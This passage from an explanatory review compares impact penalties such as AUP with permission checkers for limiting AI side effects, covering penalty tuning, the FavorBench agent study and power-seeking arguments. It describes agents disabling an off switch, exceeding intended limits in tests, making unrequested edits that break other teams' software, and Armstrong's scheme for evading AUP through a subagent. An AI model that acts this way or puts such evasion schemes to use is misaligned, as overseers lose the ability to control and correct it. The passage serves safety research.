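In the vase example, a fixed λ can become too low if the task reward rises. With a reward of 1 for delivering the box, the robot goes around the vase once λ exceeds about 0.15, so the AUP gridworlds' default of 0.67 is enough. A larger reward makes the shortcut more valuable, and above about 4.4 the robot walks through the vase even with λ at 0.67. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same constant leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. Whether a given λ is high enough therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. In their gridworld with the crate, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner when λ was small.

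If the penalty weight λ is too high, the agent does nothing. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal yields 1 − λ even by the safe route, so no agent finishes when λ exceeds 1.

A ban can also be too strict. A penalized agent will make an omelette worth 1 if λ is below about 0.81, and one worth 1,000 if λ is below about 810. A ban on irreversible change forbids both omelettes because it applies whatever the reward, which is also why it protects the vase even when the delivery fee is large.

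Krakovna and colleagues accept that a constraint works well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but they object to using one as a general rule against change. Turner and colleagues reject constrained decision processes for their purpose because designers may not be able to specify all the relevant constraints. Neither objection rules out banning particular actions that designers can name.

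A single λ can make the robot spare the vase and still break the eggs for the omelette only if it lies between the thresholds for the two tasks. Such a λ exists when each task earns a reward of 1. If delivering the box earns 10 and making the omelette still earns 1, λ must be above about 1.5 to protect the vase and below 0.81 to let the robot break the eggs, so no single value works. The designers could give each task its own λ or rescale the rewards, but they would first have to know how much reward the robot could gain by doing damage in each task.

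### Starting with a heavy penalty

Turner and colleagues suggest a way to choose λ without knowing the thresholds. Designers start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent behaves usefully. In the crate world, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. At 0.67 it takes the safe route, and it pushes the crate into the corner only at much smaller values. Designers who lower λ gradually and stop at the first success would therefore deploy the safe version.

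Constrained learning usually starts with a low penalty and increases it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), for example, slowly raises the penalty weight λ until the agent satisfies the constraint. The agent can violate the constraint until λ is high enough, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a company's live servers. If λ starts high instead, the early mistakes are mostly failures to act.

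But lowering λ is safe only if useful behavior appears before harmful behavior, as it does in the crate world. The order is reversed for a robot with one λ that earns 10 for delivering boxes and 1 for making omelettes. As its designers lower λ from 2, the robot starts walking through the vase at about 1.5, before it has made any omelettes. If the designers are watching only for an omelette, they will keep lowering λ.

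The designers also have to recognize harm. If they miss a side effect of the first useful behavior, they will stop at that λ and deploy the agent. Test conditions must resemble those in use, since a larger reward or a more tempting shortcut would require a heavier penalty. Doing nothing must also be safe, because that is what the agent does while λ is high. Turner and colleagues write only that one can "seemingly" decrease λ in this way, and their evidence comes from gridworlds.

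### Adjusting λ after each loss

Overman and Bayati, who use evaluators' scores in AUP's formula, keep adjusting λ after the agent has started work. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a),

where U is the agent's own rating of the action and Δ is the penalty for departing from a default action. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets

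new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α),

where α is the loss rate that the designers are willing to accept. This closely resembles the rule for the file agent. With the settings from one of their experiments, η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. One violation therefore takes nine harmless steps to cancel out.

Let λ̄ be a level of λ at which the agent always chooses the default action. After T steps, starting from λ₀, the guarantee is

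average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

Each loss above the target rate raises λ, so a long run of excess losses would drive λ very high. But once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes only the default action, which causes no loss, and λ stops rising. This limits the total excess, so its contribution to the average loss shrinks as T grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary.

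The guarantee limits the long-run rate of loss but allows considerable harm early on. If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, a target of 10% guarantees only that the loss rate will be at most 21% after 100 steps and about 11% after 1,000. Overman and Bayati construct an example in which an agent does harm at every step until λ has risen far enough, which with these settings would be its first 12 actions. Even a target of zero is not a ban, since the formula still allows up to 11 full losses in total.

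The guarantee also requires a default action that never causes a loss. If the default were harmful, as doing nothing is for the driver of a moving car, raising λ would push the agent toward the harm. The evaluators also have to notice when a harmful action differs from the default. Overman and Bayati show that λ never needs to exceed B/κ, where B is the most an action can gain over the default in the agent's own ratings and κ is the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives. If B is 8 and κ is 2, a λ of 4 is enough. If the evaluators barely react to one kind of harm, so that κ is only 0.1, λ may have to reach 80.

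Finally, the system needs reports of the losses. Reports that arrive late by a bounded number of steps only slow the convergence, and random errors average out. Systematic errors can keep the loss rate above the target permanently, because each unreported loss lowers λ as if the step had been harmless.

The full results for the two MACHIAVELLI games come from ten runs of 100 steps per setting. The loss counted only violations the agent could have avoided by choosing another action. The default was the action with the fewest violations, so an agent that always took it necessarily scored 0%.

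| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

As in the adversarial coding test, the violation rates were fairly close to their targets, although they slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the early losses to average out. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent with no penalty, but rewards in that game varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the agent with the loosest target earned about a fifth less than the agent with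 no penalty.

In the experiments, λ also changed with the target. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, its highest value averaged 0.82 under the 5% target and 0.49 under the 15% target. The designers chose an acceptable rate of violations, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and did not have to set λ in advance.

A target rate is a poor safeguard against harm that must never happen. An agent that destroyed the only copy of a company's database once in 10,000 steps would meet a 1% target, and raising λ afterward wouldn't restore the data. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and see it as a complement to monitoring that checks each action for such risks.

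## Which harms does each approach let through, and which harmless acts does it block?

λ sets how strongly an agent avoids what its penalty measures, but no value of λ prevents a harm that the penalty doesn't measure. Similarly, a permission checker doesn't prevent harm that an agent causes with permitted actions. Both approaches also block or discourage some harmless acts. The table compares them on eight cases, for permissions that designers wrote with the task in mind and a penalty like AUP's.

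| Act | Effect | Permissions | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting needed files in a folder the agent has to edit | harmful | allow it | discourages it |
| Deleting a database the task doesn't involve | harmful | block it | discourages it, unless the reward is large enough |
| Telling a secret to someone the agent may email | harmful | allow it | may barely register it |
| Leaving with a tool that others need | harmful | allow it, if the agent may use the tool | may barely register it |
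| Reaching the goal with a safe tool that nobody listed | harmless | block it | allows it |
| Capturing carbon dioxide at no cost during another task | beneficial | allow it, if it takes only permitted actions | discourages it |
| Making a large change that the task requires | intended | allow it | discourages it, and prevents it if λ is high |
| Steering a moving car | necessary | allow it | may discourage it, because doing nothing leads to a crash |

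### Harm within the permissions

Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. If the infected folder holds 200 files and three are infected, the permission that lets the agent delete those three also lets it delete the other 197. To limit the permission to the infected files, designers would first have to identify them, which is the job they gave the agent. Finer rules also do nothing about standing permissions that designers forgot to remove, or about permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

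An impact penalty does better here. Suppose the agent can wipe the 200-file folder with one command or delete the three infected files with three. If each command reduces reward by 0.1 and each lost file counts as an impact of 0.01, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, then wiping the folder reduces reward by 0.1 + 2λ and deleting only the infected files reduces it by 0.3 + 0.03λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.10, the agent spares the other 197 files without being told which files matter.

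### Harm that barely changes what the agent can do

Relative reachability and AUP both estimate impact from what the agent itself could still do. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) objects that this leaves out the welfare and abilities of everyone else. In its gridworld, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key, and each step lowers an agent's reward by 1. An agent that considers only its own reward leaves with the key and finishes with a reward of −24. The other agent can't get into the factory and ends with −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's reward by 1 and raise the other's to −33.

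The paper doesn't test AUP in this world. But an agent that takes the key with it can still do anything the key allows, so a penalty on changes in its own attainable utility would give it little reason to put the key back. The paper's alternative multiplies the other agent's reward by a "caring coefficient" and adds the result to the first agent's reward. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 gives the first agent a reason to return it.

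The method requires an estimate of what other agents value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to get a realistic one. A high coefficient can also make an agent meddle. In another of their examples, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner pays 50 to build a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

Both approaches can let through the disclosure of a secret. Suppose an assistant with permission to email a supplier mentions the highest price its employer would pay. The checker allows the message. A penalty based on files and tools would be close to zero, because every file is still in place and the assistant can do nearly everything it could before. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, call unintended changes to what other agents know or believe *epistemic side effects*,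 and note that earlier research had focused on physical effects such as broken vases.

Designers could include the supplier's knowledge in the state description. Relative reachability would then penalize the disclosure heavily, because the agent could never again reach a state in which the supplier doesn't know the price. But telling the supplier the delivery address is just as irreversible, so that harmless message could incur as large a penalty as the harmful one. The same team's *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023) extends an existing method to avoid some epistemic side effects in certain cases, and calls avoiding them an important remaining challenge.

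Penalties can also miss ordinary physical damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops, where leaving the door open may let the wind knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't cancel that penalty. Under AUP, closing the door could add a second penalty, because it also changes the predicted outcome. The stepwise baseline, which was meant to stop agents from undoing their own good work, therefore also removes the incentive to undo a hazard.

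In another of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and its penalty is proportional to the mass of waste. Two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 100 kg of oxygen and the other 10 kg of poison. Without a penalty, the system has no preference between them. With any penalty light enough to keep the plant running, it chooses the poison. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP's auxiliary functions could express which kinds of waste matter. But designers would then have to specify those values correctly, and the penalty is there because that is difficult.

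### Harmless acts that each approach stops

A permission list blocks any route to a goal that nobody thought to allow, even a harmless one. Suppose an agent has to draw a chart, its approved plotting tool is broken, and the computer has a second tool that could draw it safely. If the second tool isn't on the list, the agent can't use it. An impact penalty would allow it, because drawing a chart with either tool changes very little.

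Penalties instead discourage large changes, including good ones. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent running the chemical plant should capture carbon dioxide if it finds a way to do so at no cost, but a penalty would push it to leave the carbon dioxide alone. They acknowledge that very good surprises may be rare.

The problem is more serious when the large change is the purpose of the task. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, describes an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. After curing it, the AI might act to keep the world's annual death statistics unchanged. This is offsetting again, and the stepwise baseline would remove the incentive. But the cure would still count as an enormous impact, so designers would have to set λ low enough for the cure to be worthwhile. If the cure had a reward of 100 and an impact of 1,000,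 λ would have to be below 0.1. A harmful shortcut with an impact of 5 would then reduce the agent's reward by less than 0.5. Permissions don't have this problem, because a laboratory can authorize the experiments a cure requires without authorizing anything else.

People soon notice when a checker refuses a legitimate call, but an agent that passes up a beneficial act because of a penalty may leave no trace of the decision.

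### When doing nothing is dangerous

Most impact penalties treat doing nothing (the no-op) as safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Comparing the agent's actions with inaction from an earlier point may not help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

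AUP can heavily penalize an agent for preventing harm when the no-op is unsafe. Suppose one idle time step is long enough to cause a crash, and the only auxiliary function is worth 10 if the car stays on the road and 0.1 after a crash. If the agent steers safely, PENALTY is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 and SCALE is 0.1, so the ratio is 99. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 66 in reward for avoiding the crash. A worse crash would reduce SCALE and so increase the penalty for preventing it.

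Penalizing only losses removes the penalty for steering, but the baseline is then too lenient. The agent could scrape a row of parked cars without penalty as long as it ended up better off than it would have in the crash.

In practice, a driving agent acts many times a second, so a single no-op makes little difference and distorts the comparison less. But detecting delayed effects then requires rollouts, and in an inaction rollout the agent does nothing after its first action. The car may crash in both simulated futures, whether that first action was good or bad, so comparing them is a poor measure of how well the agent drives. Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault for an agent that jumps, since the rollout doesn't let it prepare to land. They suggest having the rollout follow the agent's actual policy instead.

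Designers could also replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

Permissions have a similar problem. Denying by default protects a file server because a refused request changes nothing. But if a checker refuses a car's command to brake, the car keeps moving. Where doing nothing can be dangerous, a checker needs a safe action to substitute for the one it refuses, and choosing that action takes much the same expert knowledge as choosing a safe baseline.

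### Effects that nobody can predict

A more general objection to impact penalties is that every act has vast consequences. Weather is chaotic, so a robot that takes one step to the left will eventually change where storms form. Lindner and colleagues explain that in such an environment, the state after any action differs greatly from the state after a no-op. The penalty is then large for every action, so the agent does nothing. If designers lower the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent acts, it may cause damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change.

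The problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting details, since they will find more differences to count. It matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects, because an agent can do most jobs without them. Most jobs do require moving, so the problem is more serious if moving has such effects.

One reply is to describe the world more coarsely, so that an agent forecasting demand for an online shop, for example, can work with total orders and ignore individual customers. Lindner and colleagues object that chaos also affects coarse features, such as next month's weather, and that an advanced agent may change its own description of the world. A commenter on the blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact* worries that a powerful AI might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects and keep the coarse features of the world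 on their original path. This worry applies when the baseline is how the world would have continued without the AI. Under the stepwise baseline, launching the nanotechnology would be a large departure from doing nothing.

A more promising reply is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. If A is the agent's sequence of actions and B the baseline's, the penalty would measure how far

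p(state | A) differs from p(state | B),

where both probabilities average over every disturbance the agent didn't cause. Whether the robot steps left or stands still, the chance of rain on a given day next year might be 30%, so the weather adds nothing to the penalty. If it steps into the vase, the chance that the vase is whole next year might fall from 99% to 0, which adds a lot. Lindner and colleagues found this idea promising, but in 2021 they knew of no method that had implemented it.

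Arbital describes a loophole called "chaotic permissiveness". If any action will move all the atoms in the atmosphere anyway, an AI might as well move them where it wants them. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes would largely close this loophole. An agent that could deliberately cause a storm would raise the storm's probability and incur a penalty for it. If the weather is too chaotic to predict, the agent can't steer it toward a chosen outcome either. AI Impacts, a research group, explains that chaos makes reliable prediction of some things impossible for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty, although it may still be able to predict their statistics. The penalty must use a model at least as good as the agent's own, or the agent could cause effects that go unpenalized.

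A third reply is to penalize changes in attainable utility, which is how well an agent could pursue various goals. Moving a rain shower from Tuesday to Wednesday rearranges an enormous number of air molecules but hardly affects an agent's ability to pursue most practical goals, whereas a hurricane would affect it substantially. This works only if the auxiliary functions used to measure attainable utility describe things at the scale of streets and buildings. Functions that assigned random numbers to arrangements of molecules would respond mostly to noise.

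A checker still works when effects are unpredictable, because it doesn't compare futures, but its guarantee is weaker. The bound on harm covers every state that permitted actions could lead to. If sending one email could change the weather, those states include hurricanes. For the bound to be useful, designers must count only the consequences they can reasonably trace to the agent, and a penalty needs a similar limit.

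### What designers have to know in advance

To write good permissions, designers need to know which actions the task requires and what each action can do. This is hardest for general-purpose agents, whose tasks keep changing. Designers don't have to predict how the agent will behave or assign a number to each harm.

An impact penalty doesn't require a list of actions, but its designers have to supply four other things:

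- **A baseline.** They must know what would happen if the agent did nothing, and whether that would be safe.
- **Auxiliary reward functions.** These have to respond to the kinds of change that matter. Random ones were enough in small gridworlds, but they may miss a disclosed secret or a missing key.
- **A model of the environment.** Rollouts require predictions of what follows each action, including effects on people and systems that the agent doesn't observe.
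- **A penalty weight.** The right λ differs from task to task.

Designers can search for a good value of the penalty weight λ by starting high and lowering it, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values can be very small, so the search may skip it. For example, if only values between 0.8 and 0.9 produce safe and useful behavior, designers who start at 2 and go down in steps of 0.25 will try 1.0, where the agent does nothing, and then 0.75, where it does damage.

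Designers can get some of this knowledge from other people. Lindner and colleagues describe one method that asks a human overseer which features of the environment the agent may change, and another that infers what people care about from how they have arranged their surroundings. Asking users similar questions could help designers set the agent's permissions.

### Two helpful agents and an absent team

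*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language-model agents in a setting where permissions allowed harm and a penalty reduced it. In its benchmark, FavorBench, two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. The platform lets each agent edit only the files it owns. To complete its task, one agent needs a change to a file that the other owns, and is supposed to ask a reviewer to make it. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding.

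The second agent often edits its own file on the first agent's behalf, though nobody tells it to help and it gets nothing for doing so. The researchers call this a favor. In "trap" tasks, the obvious edit breaks an absent team's software, but a safe alternative always exists. For example, an agent that needs larger pages of data can get the owner to raise a limit that every service shares or, more safely, to add a separate limit for the agent's service.

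Every favor was within the owner's permissions. In one set of runs with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna, half the tasks were traps, and owners did favors on 86% of all tasks. A prompt that told agents to make only the changes their own tasks required ended the favors. But at least 74% of the favors had been harmless by the benchmark's tests, even if every trap task had included one. Under the new rule, the first agent completed none of its tasks. In other runs, where the reviewer remained available throughout, there were no favors and the first agent completed 93% of its tasks. How much useful work a strict limit blocks therefore depends largely on whether the agent has a working way to request an exception.

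In the experiment, the agents were only instructed to follow the own-task rule. Choudhury and colleagues also prove that a rule limiting each agent's edits to what its own task needs would prevent all harm if the reviewer approves only safe changes and if edits within an agent's own task are always safe. The second assumption can fail, as in the virus example, where deleting files in the infected folder is part of the task.

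The penalty experiment ran the same model 20 times on each of ten trap tasks. Normally, agents earned 10 points for each test their work passed. Under the penalty, both agents were also told in the prompt that they would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they received a running record of their losses. Two other groups received no penalty but got reports of what they had broken. "Raw" feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and "causal" feedback also identified the exact change that caused each failure.

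| | No penalty | Penalty | Raw feedback | Causal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a favor | 77.5% | 70.5% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Share of favors that did harm | 43.9% | 24.1% | 25.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmful favors in 200 tasks | 68 | 34 | 42 | 36 |
| Harmless favors in 200 tasks | 87 | 107 | 123 | 138 |

The last two rows follow from the percentages. The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, and harmless favors became more common, so agents were often finding safer ways to help. They also sometimes withheld help that would have been safe. In one matched pair of runs, the owner made a harmless change to how long a service kept its logs when there was no penalty. Under the penalty, it only endorsed the change and left the first agent waiting for the absent reviewer. The first agent's success rate and the rate of favors both fell by 7 percentage points.

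The result is good evidence that this model takes a stated harm to others into account. It is weaker evidence that the penalty was responsible, because agents also learned from the running record that they had caused harm. Agents given causal feedback but no penalty did almost as few harmful favors, though they were also instructed to take past failures into account. The experiment used one model and one penalty size, and the results might differ with others. In the main tests without a penalty, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 harmed the absent team in at most 1.4% of its favors on trap tasks.

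The study provides little evidence about general impact measures such as relative reachability and AUP. The researchers knew which harm they wanted to prevent and had tests that detected it, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work when designers haven't anticipated the harm. They also put the penalty in the prompt instead of training the agents to maximize a penalized reward. AUP might well have missed the harm in these tasks, because an owner that raises a shared limit can lower it again at any time. Its own attainable utilities would hardly change, even though the absent team's software stopped working.

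## How does each approach hold up as agents become more capable?

An impact penalty restrains an agent only if the agent pursues the penalized reward. A permission checker or sandbox restrains an agent whatever it pursues, but only where the enforcement has no gaps. A more capable agent is better at finding plans whose effects the penalty formula doesn't count, and routes that the checker or sandbox doesn't cover.

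### What the agent pursues and what the checker covers

The gridworld agents in the AUP experiments had no objective except the penalized reward. With language models, however, designers use reward only in training, and the finished model may have acquired other aims. Turner has since added a warning to his older writing on AUP that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an agent's goal, since rewards only shape what the agent learns.

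Thorstad describes an agent that learned the wrong thing from a reasonable reward. Its designers trained it to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained under an impact penalty could similarly learn to avoid only the kinds of breakage it met in training. Thorstad doubts that language models would go wrong so badly, because any current model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is some evidence, but being able to explain a mistake doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it.

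A checker with no gaps limits harm however skilled the agent is, but if the checker has a gap, a more skilled agent is much more likely to find it. Suppose a weak agent finds the gap on one task in 1,000 and a stronger one on one task in 10. Over 100 tasks, the weak agent has about a 10% chance of finding it, and the stronger one is almost certain to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had reached systems outside their intended limits during tests.

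Gaps in a checker are also easier to find and fix than flaws in an agent's aims. An engineer can test a checker by sending it forbidden requests, and closing a gap closes it for every agent the checker covers. An agent with the wrong aims may have a reason to hide them during testing.

### Turner's case for penalizing power

In 2020, Turner argued that a penalty on gaining power could restrain even a very capable agent, as long as the agent actually pursued the penalized reward. His argument rests on what he called the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which holds that an agent optimally pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want tends to cause a catastrophe because it has an incentive to gain power.

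Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for almost everyone, whatever their goals. He then makes two claims:

1. As long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve most of what they value. With energy, time and resources, they can rebuild.
2. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only if it needs the power for its own goal.

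If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an agent that values harming people for its own sake, or an AI that could accidentally start a war by mismanaging a power grid. He also leaves out harms that arise from many people deploying such agents at once.

The conjecture concerns only catastrophes, so the missing factory key and the disclosed secret aren't counterexamples. But it depends heavily on how power is measured. Turner points out that a very capable agent's power to pursue its task could grow without limit while its measured power stayed the same. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, which seems a good proxy for power because money and allies would both help an agent avoid shutdown.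 The agent could build a device that watches its behavior and, whenever it tries to increase its chance of survival, holds that chance at its original level.

His revised penalty therefore uses the agent's own task reward R as the auxiliary function. The agent can't become better at pursuing R without the formula registering it. With V and Q both calculated for R, the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · max(G, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)),

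where G is the expected V of the next state after action a, minus the expected V of the next state after a no-op. Using V of the next state leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent pays nothing for simply earning reward. The "max" means that it pays only for gains, so it can give up power for free. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best policy and the agent does nothing.

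The new denominator is the value lost by waiting one step, and it fixes a fault in the original AUP. In the server example, suppose the task itself gives a reward of 0.10 per step without administrator rights and 0.14 with them, γ is 0.99, and the rights stay available. Having them permanently is worth 3.96 more than never having them. Under the original formula, the ratio is 0.003, so λ would have to exceed about 1,400 to deter the agent. Under the revised formula, G is 14.00 − 13.96 = 0.04 and the denominator is 13.96 − 13.92 = 0.04, so the ratio is about 1 and a λ of 4 is enough. If the chance to get the rights is about to vanish, G is 4 and the denominator is 3.96, so the ratio is again about 1.

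But the ratio is also about 1 for much larger gains. When an action is the best one for R and earns the same immediate reward as a no-op, the denominator equals γ · G, so the ratio is always 1/γ. Suppose another action would permanently raise the agent's reward from 0.10 to 1.00 per step. That is worth 89.1, but the penalty is still 1.01λ. With λ at 5, the agent refuses the administrator rights but takes this other action, which gives it far more power.

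Turner's argument for safety requires the formula to penalize catastrophic plans much more than useful ones, perhaps ten times as much. If it does, designers who lower λ gradually will get a helpful agent before reaching a level that permits catastrophe. Because the penalty for a single step is limited to about λ, the argument holds only if a catastrophic plan involves many more power-gaining steps than a useful one. That may be true of taking over a country, but it is less clearly true of stealing one password.

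The revised penalty also no longer serves AUP's original purpose. Breaking a vase doesn't make a robot better at delivering boxes, so the penalty for it is zero. Turner tested the formula in the gridworld with the off switch. With the revised penalty, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original without a world model.

### Power placed in another agent

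Stuart Armstrong designed impact measures himself and found they worked only in narrow circumstances. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he argues that an agent under AUP can often build a second agent, or *subagent*, without incurring the penalty, and that the subagent can then become very powerful. He later combined several posts on the problem into *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

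AUP's weakness is that it measures only the original agent's own abilities. Suppose agent A could collect 10 under its one auxiliary function if it did nothing. If A builds an obedient helper, it could use the helper to collect 15, so PENALTY/SCALE is 0.5 and AUP works as intended. But A could instead build a helper, B, that pursues A's task reward without any penalty, ignores A's orders, and keeps the amount A can collect at exactly 10. The penalty is then zero because A's attainable utility hasn't changed. A can go on doing nothing without penalty while B takes over whatever is useful for earning the task reward.

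Turner's revision was partly a response to this. If the auxiliary function is R itself, B has to hold down A's ability to pursue R, which seems to defeat the purpose of building B. Armstrong replied with a scheme based on timing. Suppose A needs ten steps to build B. A programs B to hold A still for one step before starting work if B is ready on time, and to start immediately if B is ready one step late. B begins work at the same moment in both cases, so at every step of construction, pausing is worth as much as continuing. G is zero throughout, and once B exists, A can go back to doing nothing.

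Turner largely accepted Armstrong's diagnosis that AUP fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. He considered this a flaw in how the formula measures inaction, and expected that a better design might fix it, as redesigns had resolved earlier objections. He also conceded that none of his other improvements had solved the problem, which is some evidence that it is harder. Another reply is that B's commitment to keep A's abilities constant might limit what B can do, though it is unclear how much. Both sides argue from thought experiments.

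Permissions face the same problem when one agent delegates work to another. The finance sub-agent that paid an invoice for an agent with read-only authority is an ordinary case of power placed elsewhere. But here the remedy is simpler to state. If A′ is the set of actions open to the first agent and B′ the set open to the one it creates, the checker can require

B′ ⊆ A′.

The second agent can then do only what the first was already allowed to do, so the worst reachable outcome stays the same unless it depends on speed or on doing two things at once. Software can compare the two agents' permissions without knowing either agent's goals. A corresponding repair to AUP would require determining which of B's abilities exist because of A, including any that B acquires years later.

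The subset rule fails if B gets its authority from somewhere else. An agent might persuade a more privileged colleague to act for it, which is the risk that Parisel's measure of effective autonomy is meant to capture. An agent that started B on a computer outside the company's control would also escape the rule. But where the checker can enforce the rule, A gains nothing by choosing B's goals cleverly.

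### Do the theorems support the conjecture?

Turner's conjecture would be more convincing with a mathematical proof that agents with flawed goals seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* comes closest to this. It proves that, under certain conditions, moving toward a larger set of options is optimal under most rearrangements of the rewards. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

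Thorstad argues that this falls well short of showing that agents will disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree, no matter how much it harms others. He makes three objections to the theorems.

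First, they concern avoiding shutdown. That would explain why an agent already determined to take control is hard to stop, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to want control in the first place.

Thorstad's second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If agents really would go, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to behavior.

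The third objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show how the agent will behave. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping them would make him a robber, but because of how people learn their values, he could not easily have ended up with the swapped ones. Thorstad thinks the same is true of capable AI systems with reasonably good training.

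Dreamland also exposes a weakness in AUP when the auxiliary functions assign random numbers to states. Under the formula for random rewards, an agent that can settle in any of 99 sheep-counting states has a power of 0.99, compared with 0.50 for an agent in a single shutdown state. AUP would treat entering Dreamland instead of shutting down as a large gain in power, although the agent can only count sheep there.

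Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad denies, in reply to an earlier version of his argument. Tarsney considers an agent whose final goals are random, meaning that they favor no outcome in advance and rule none out. The agent chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about some set of probability distributions over outcomes, which Tarsney calls lotteries. One position gives more power than another if it offers a wider set. He proves three results about such choices:

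- If the wider set contains every lottery in the narrower one and others besides, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.
- If the wider set contains the narrower one only after someone relabels the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

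Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so the first two results seldom apply exactly. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. In many situations, then, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. The exception is an agent that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A position from which an agent can bring about any lottery offers everything that every other position does, so it ranks above them all.

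This exception matters for the most capable agents, because they are the most likely to have such an opportunity. But the result concerns random goals, so Thorstad's third objection applies to it too. Tarsney doesn't claim that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky, partly because he is unsure how hard it will be to train the tendency out.

This dispute affects the case for AUP less than it might seem. The theorems and Thorstad's objections are about whether flawed goals lead to power-seeking, while Turner's safety argument depends mainly on the claim that catastrophes seldom happen without it. If Thorstad is right, agents will try to gain power less often, so a penalty on gaining power will be needed less often, but it would still work when they did try. A catastrophe that an agent caused by mistake, without seeking power, would be stronger evidence against Turner, because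 the penalty would not have prevented it.

### How much designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a pessimistic conclusion about capable agents without relying on random goals or a definition of power. They ask how much information designers must put into a reward function before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their model has a true reward, which captures what the designers want, and a *proxy* reward, which the agent maximizes with full knowledge of its environment. Both rewards are consequentialist in the paper's sense, meaning they depend only on outcomes.

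In their model, Marklund and colleagues compare two levels of performance. The first, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a superintelligent robot skillfully maximizes an arbitrary reward function. The robot might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They assume the second result is far worse and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, set between the two.

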